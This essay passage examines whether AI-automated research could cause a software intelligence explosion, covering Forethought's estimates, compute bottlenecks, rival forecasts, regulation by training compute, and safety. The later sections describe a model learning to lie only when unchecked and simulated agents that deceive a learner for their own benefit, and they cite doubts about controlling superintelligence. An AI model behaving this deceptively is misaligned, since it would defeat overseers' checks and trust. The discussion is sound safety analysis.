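Suppose r is 2. Once the AI researchers have doubled the total effort, software is four times as efficient, so the company has four times as much research labour. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but with four times the labour it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling of effort takes 1.4 times as long. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up only if r is greater than 1.

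Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It began with data on image recognition and made five adjustments:

| Consideration | r after including it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in image recognition, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pre-training | 4 |
| The company gets no extra chips for experiments | 3 |
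| Researchers can't look for methods that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are rough judgements, and the result is close enough to 1 that an error in any of them could change the answer. Without the doubling in the second row, for example, r would have fallen to about 0.85 even before the last adjustment.

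At the median, the feedback loop is also quite weak. After Forethought adjusts for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the limited number of chips, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial boost when AI takes over the research, which Forethought estimates at eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. Software that used to double every three months would then double every 11 days. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take 37% longer than the last, and progress would return to its old pace after about eight months.

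The effective limit eventually ends the process. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at that limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then begins to slow. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range of 6 to 16, progress would speed up for nearly two orders of magnitude before slowing. If the limit were only two orders of magnitude away, progress would start slowing after software had improved little more than twofold.

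Forethought concludes that the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Compressing thirty years into one would need either about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a radically new approach. The model leaves out such approaches, so its results provide little information about leapfrogging.

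### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A company with a million AI researchers could still run only as many experiments as its data centres had capacity for.

In Forethought's model, research output is the square root of the product of labour and computation. If computation stays fixed, 100 times as much labour therefore produces ten times as much research. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so labour increases 900-fold. After an allowance for duplicated work, the formula gives a 15-fold acceleration. Five AI researchers who answered a survey typically expected a smaller acceleration, about 5-fold for AI progress as a whole, though their guesses ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

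Under the formula, enough extra researchers can always make up for missing chips. That would be wrong if every promising idea needed a full-scale test. AI researchers might then triple the value of each experiment by choosing experiments better, but adding more researchers would achieve nothing further.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance limited computing power won't slow such an explosion until its late stages, though Forethought labels the piece as one of its less confident ones. One reason is that more efficient methods also reduce the computing power experiments need. In another survey, AI researchers thought that a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only 40%.

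The history of language models gives more support to the objection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of a 22,000-fold gain to ideas that help more at larger compute budgets, and less than a 100-fold gain to everything else. A 100-fold gain has about 46% of the doublings in a 22,000-fold gain, while Forethought's adjustment for fixed hardware kept 56%. Keeping 46% would lower Forethought's median r from 1.2 to about 1, which is the dividing line.

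Training could cause delays too, since each new generation of models takes months to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Adding this delay to the later model barely changed the results.

### Patel and Erdil

Two well-informed people reached quite different conclusions in November 2026 about what would follow. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

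Patel's main reason for the change is how quickly AI has learned to solve open problems in mathematics, largely by persisting and by connecting ideas from different areas. AI research may suit these strengths even better, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while a laboratory can use a training method as soon as it sees that the method works. Patel mentions AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If combining what the field already knows would produce other good ideas, AI systems might find them quickly.

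Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is finding a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by proposing several measures, including the loss on unseen text, how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to game, but some are expensive to run at full scale, and small-scale versions can give misleading results.

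Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. At Forethought's rate of one order of magnitude per year, software alone would have to improve by six orders of magnitude to match that progress. The low end of Forethought's range allows no more than that, so Patel's forecast is plausible only if the ceiling is fairly distant or new chips contribute much of the progress.

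In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a software intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that the evidence is good enough to expect a feedback loop to continue for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses such as data inefficiency to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated the research. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is much sooner than the three decades to AGI that he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed with Patel in 2025.

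METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't settle the disagreement, because the speedup could be an early part of the initial boost, whatever the value of r. It would be better evidence if each doubling of efficiency at a company took less time than the last while its chips stayed fixed.

Progress could also be more gradual, even if AI does most of the work. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

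Better learning methods can't replace information that nobody has collected. Even an optimal learner needs about 9,600 flips to estimate the bias of a roughly fair coin to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. An AI company can use a data centre to generate endless mathematics problems, but not to find out how patients will respond to a new drug. A software intelligence explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians well before superhuman doctors.

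### Cheaper for everyone, better for the biggest spenders

If efficiency improves for everybody, more people can train a model to a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

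Everybody can also train a better model for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose a university has $1 million to spend and a laboratory has $1 billion. After a tenfold improvement in efficiency, the university can train a model that used to cost $10 million, and the laboratory can train one that used to cost $10 billion. The laboratory still has a thousand times as much effective computation, so it will probably be the first to reach any new capability.

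A laboratory's lead matters less if the task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve the results. A lead matters more in direct competition, such as financial trading, where being slightly better can win most of the reward. A leader can also secure its position by attracting customers before others catch up.

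Data efficiency has similar effects. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, partly disagree with the common belief that it would help small firms compete with large ones that own a lot of data. Better data efficiency would open up fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as ancient languages, medical tests and robotics. But a large firm often gains more from the same improvement. If better recommendations raise sales by 5%, a shop with $10 billion in sales gains $500 million, while a shop with $1 million in sales gains $50,000.

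Thresholds can concentrate an industry further. Suppose a driverless car needs a safety score of 95 before anyone will buy it, and two firms have scores of 90 and 80. If an improvement adds seven points to both scores, only the first firm can sell its cars.

### Whether small developers catch up

Small developers might catch up in the end even if their budgets never grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). They assume that a model trained with C operations has a loss of

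1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155.

The 1.7 is the part that no amount of computation can remove. The second term is avoidable loss, and it shrinks for both developers:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $190 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

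The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, because the leader has almost nothing left to gain. By year 20 the leader would have to spend about $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Its budget would have to stop growing before then, which would help the meek developer catch up.

This convergence comes from a ceiling on skill at predicting human text. A ceiling on learning efficiency could have the opposite effect. If methods had stopped improving in year 0, the gap in year 10 would be 0.43 instead of 0.09, because a developer with a fixed budget catches up mostly through better methods. The ceiling would matter less if methods reached it only after large gains, when both developers were already close to the minimum loss. So if learning efficiency is already close to its ceiling, the biggest spenders could keep a large advantage for many years.

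Even a small gap in loss may matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better. By their formula, the judge would need only about 80 tokens, or a short paragraph, to detect a gap of 0.03. Small differences in accuracy also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one with 98% accuracy completes it only 13% of the time.

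The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run had come closer to the best models on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error, since those models can go beyond what human text contains.

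All these comparisons assume that everyone gets the better methods. If a laboratory with $10 million found a method 100 times as efficient and kept it secret, it could match a rival with $1 billion. But a very short method would be hard to keep secret. Chollet's 10,000 lines of code would take about 400 kilobytes, small enough to send by email.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, therefore thinks laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The laboratories might then feel unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong.

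### Rules based on training computation

Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such a threshold is convenient because regulators can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. It also focuses oversight on large developers, where Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first. They think this oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

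A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10^26 operations, and training a model with a certain dangerous capability takes exactly that many. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation after about two years and four months. With Forethought's eightfold acceleration, the same reduction would take about 15 weeks, which is probably less time than a legislature needs to amend the rule.

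A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers. Forethought assumes that training an AI to replace AI researchers will take 10^28 operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. At the price Gundlach and colleagues use, 10^17 operations per dollar, 10^28 operations would cost $100 billion and 10^24 would cost $10 million. Only a few companies and governments could afford $100 billion, but thousands of organisations could afford $10 million.

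A regulatory threshold on training computation would work better once learning methods had reached their limit, because the computation needed for a given capability would stop falling. Regulators could then set the threshold once. It would be more useful if the limit were close to current methods, because dangerous models might then always require a large data centre. If methods could improve much further, ordinary office computers might eventually be enough, and no practical threshold would cover them.

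Forethought recommends that, during a software intelligence explosion, regulators also monitor companies' research progress and test their most powerful internal models. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. For example, a leading laboratory could use its model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In areas where attack is much easier than defence, which may include biotechnology, they think governments may have to restrict access to the capability itself.

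Data efficiency also affects misuse. Tucker and colleagues point out that fake videos would be much less of a problem if each one required thousands of hours of footage, but by 2020 a system could make one from as few as 32 frames. The overall effect on misuse depends on how much the same improvement helps defenders.

### Systems that theory can describe

Near-optimal learning might make AI easier to understand. Christiano and researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed for years about whether safety research should prepare for this. The MIRI researchers wanted to find out how an ideal reasoner would work and then build systems that approximate it. For example, a simple chess program considers each move, assumes the opponent will make the best reply, and chooses the move with the best result. Anyone who knows this rule can explain why the program made a particular move, whereas nobody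 can explain a large neural network's choices so easily.

Christiano thought the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and the most capable systems would probably learn them. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so they are unlikely to build a better kind of AI before everyone else. Christiano therefore preferred to look for ways to make whatever technology worked best, such as deep learning, pursue what people want. If that proved impossible, a clear explanation of the obstacle would at least help persuade laboratories to coordinate.

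If Chollet is right that the best learners search for short programs, the MIRI approach is more likely to work, because people might be able to read the programs and the theory of ideal learners might describe how the search works. If neural networks reach the optimum first, the theory may describe only their behaviour, since a well-trained network can predict almost exactly as a Bayesian learner would without containing a recognisable list of hypotheses. It can also be nearly ideal on average but fail badly on rare tasks, which is a serious weakness if those tasks include the emergencies where safety matters most.

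An optimal method may not be simple. The best program for a particular machine may depend on many details of its chips and tasks, and Legg showed that fast, powerful predictors must be complicated. A principled method may also be unsafe. Solomonoff induction considers every program, including some that simulate intelligent beings with their own goals. Those beings could predict correctly for a long time so that the learner relies on them, then give a false prediction when it would benefit them. Christiano and the MIRI researchers took this possibility seriously.

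Safe methods could also have more trouble competing with unsafe ones once efficiency stops improving. Suppose the safe version of a method costs twice as much as the unsafe one. While efficiency triples every year, the safe version takes only about eight months to reach the unsafe version's current cost. Once methods stop improving, it stays twice as expensive unless safety researchers reduce the extra cost. They would have more time to do that, but an unsafe competitor would keep its advantage in the meantime.

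### Learning from fewer human examples

Today's models learn from trillions of words that people wrote, and they pick up human ideas and habits along with the facts. A more efficient learner could become capable with far less human text. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case, since it used no human games. The good behaviour of current models would therefore be weaker evidence about how a more efficient learner would behave. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

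Needing little data would also help with safety. At 250 words a minute, one person working full-time could read the 100 million words of an efficient learner's early training in a little over three years, but would need about 250,000 years to read the 7.5 trillion words used to train a current model. A team of a hundred could check all of the efficient learner's early training data within a couple of weeks and remove anything they didn't want it to learn.

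The fewer examples a learner sees, the more its behaviour depends on its inductive bias. Suppose a model sees a thousand conversations in which an assistant tells the truth, and someone could have checked every answer. "Tell the truth" and "tell the truth when someone might check" fit all of them equally well. A preference for short rules would favour the first. But if later training rewarded the model for lies that went undetected, the second rule would fit better, and an efficient learner would need only a few such rewards to switch to it.

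That later training could happen with very little human involvement. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing faulty rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. They would have much longer to do so if progress towards the ceiling were gradual.
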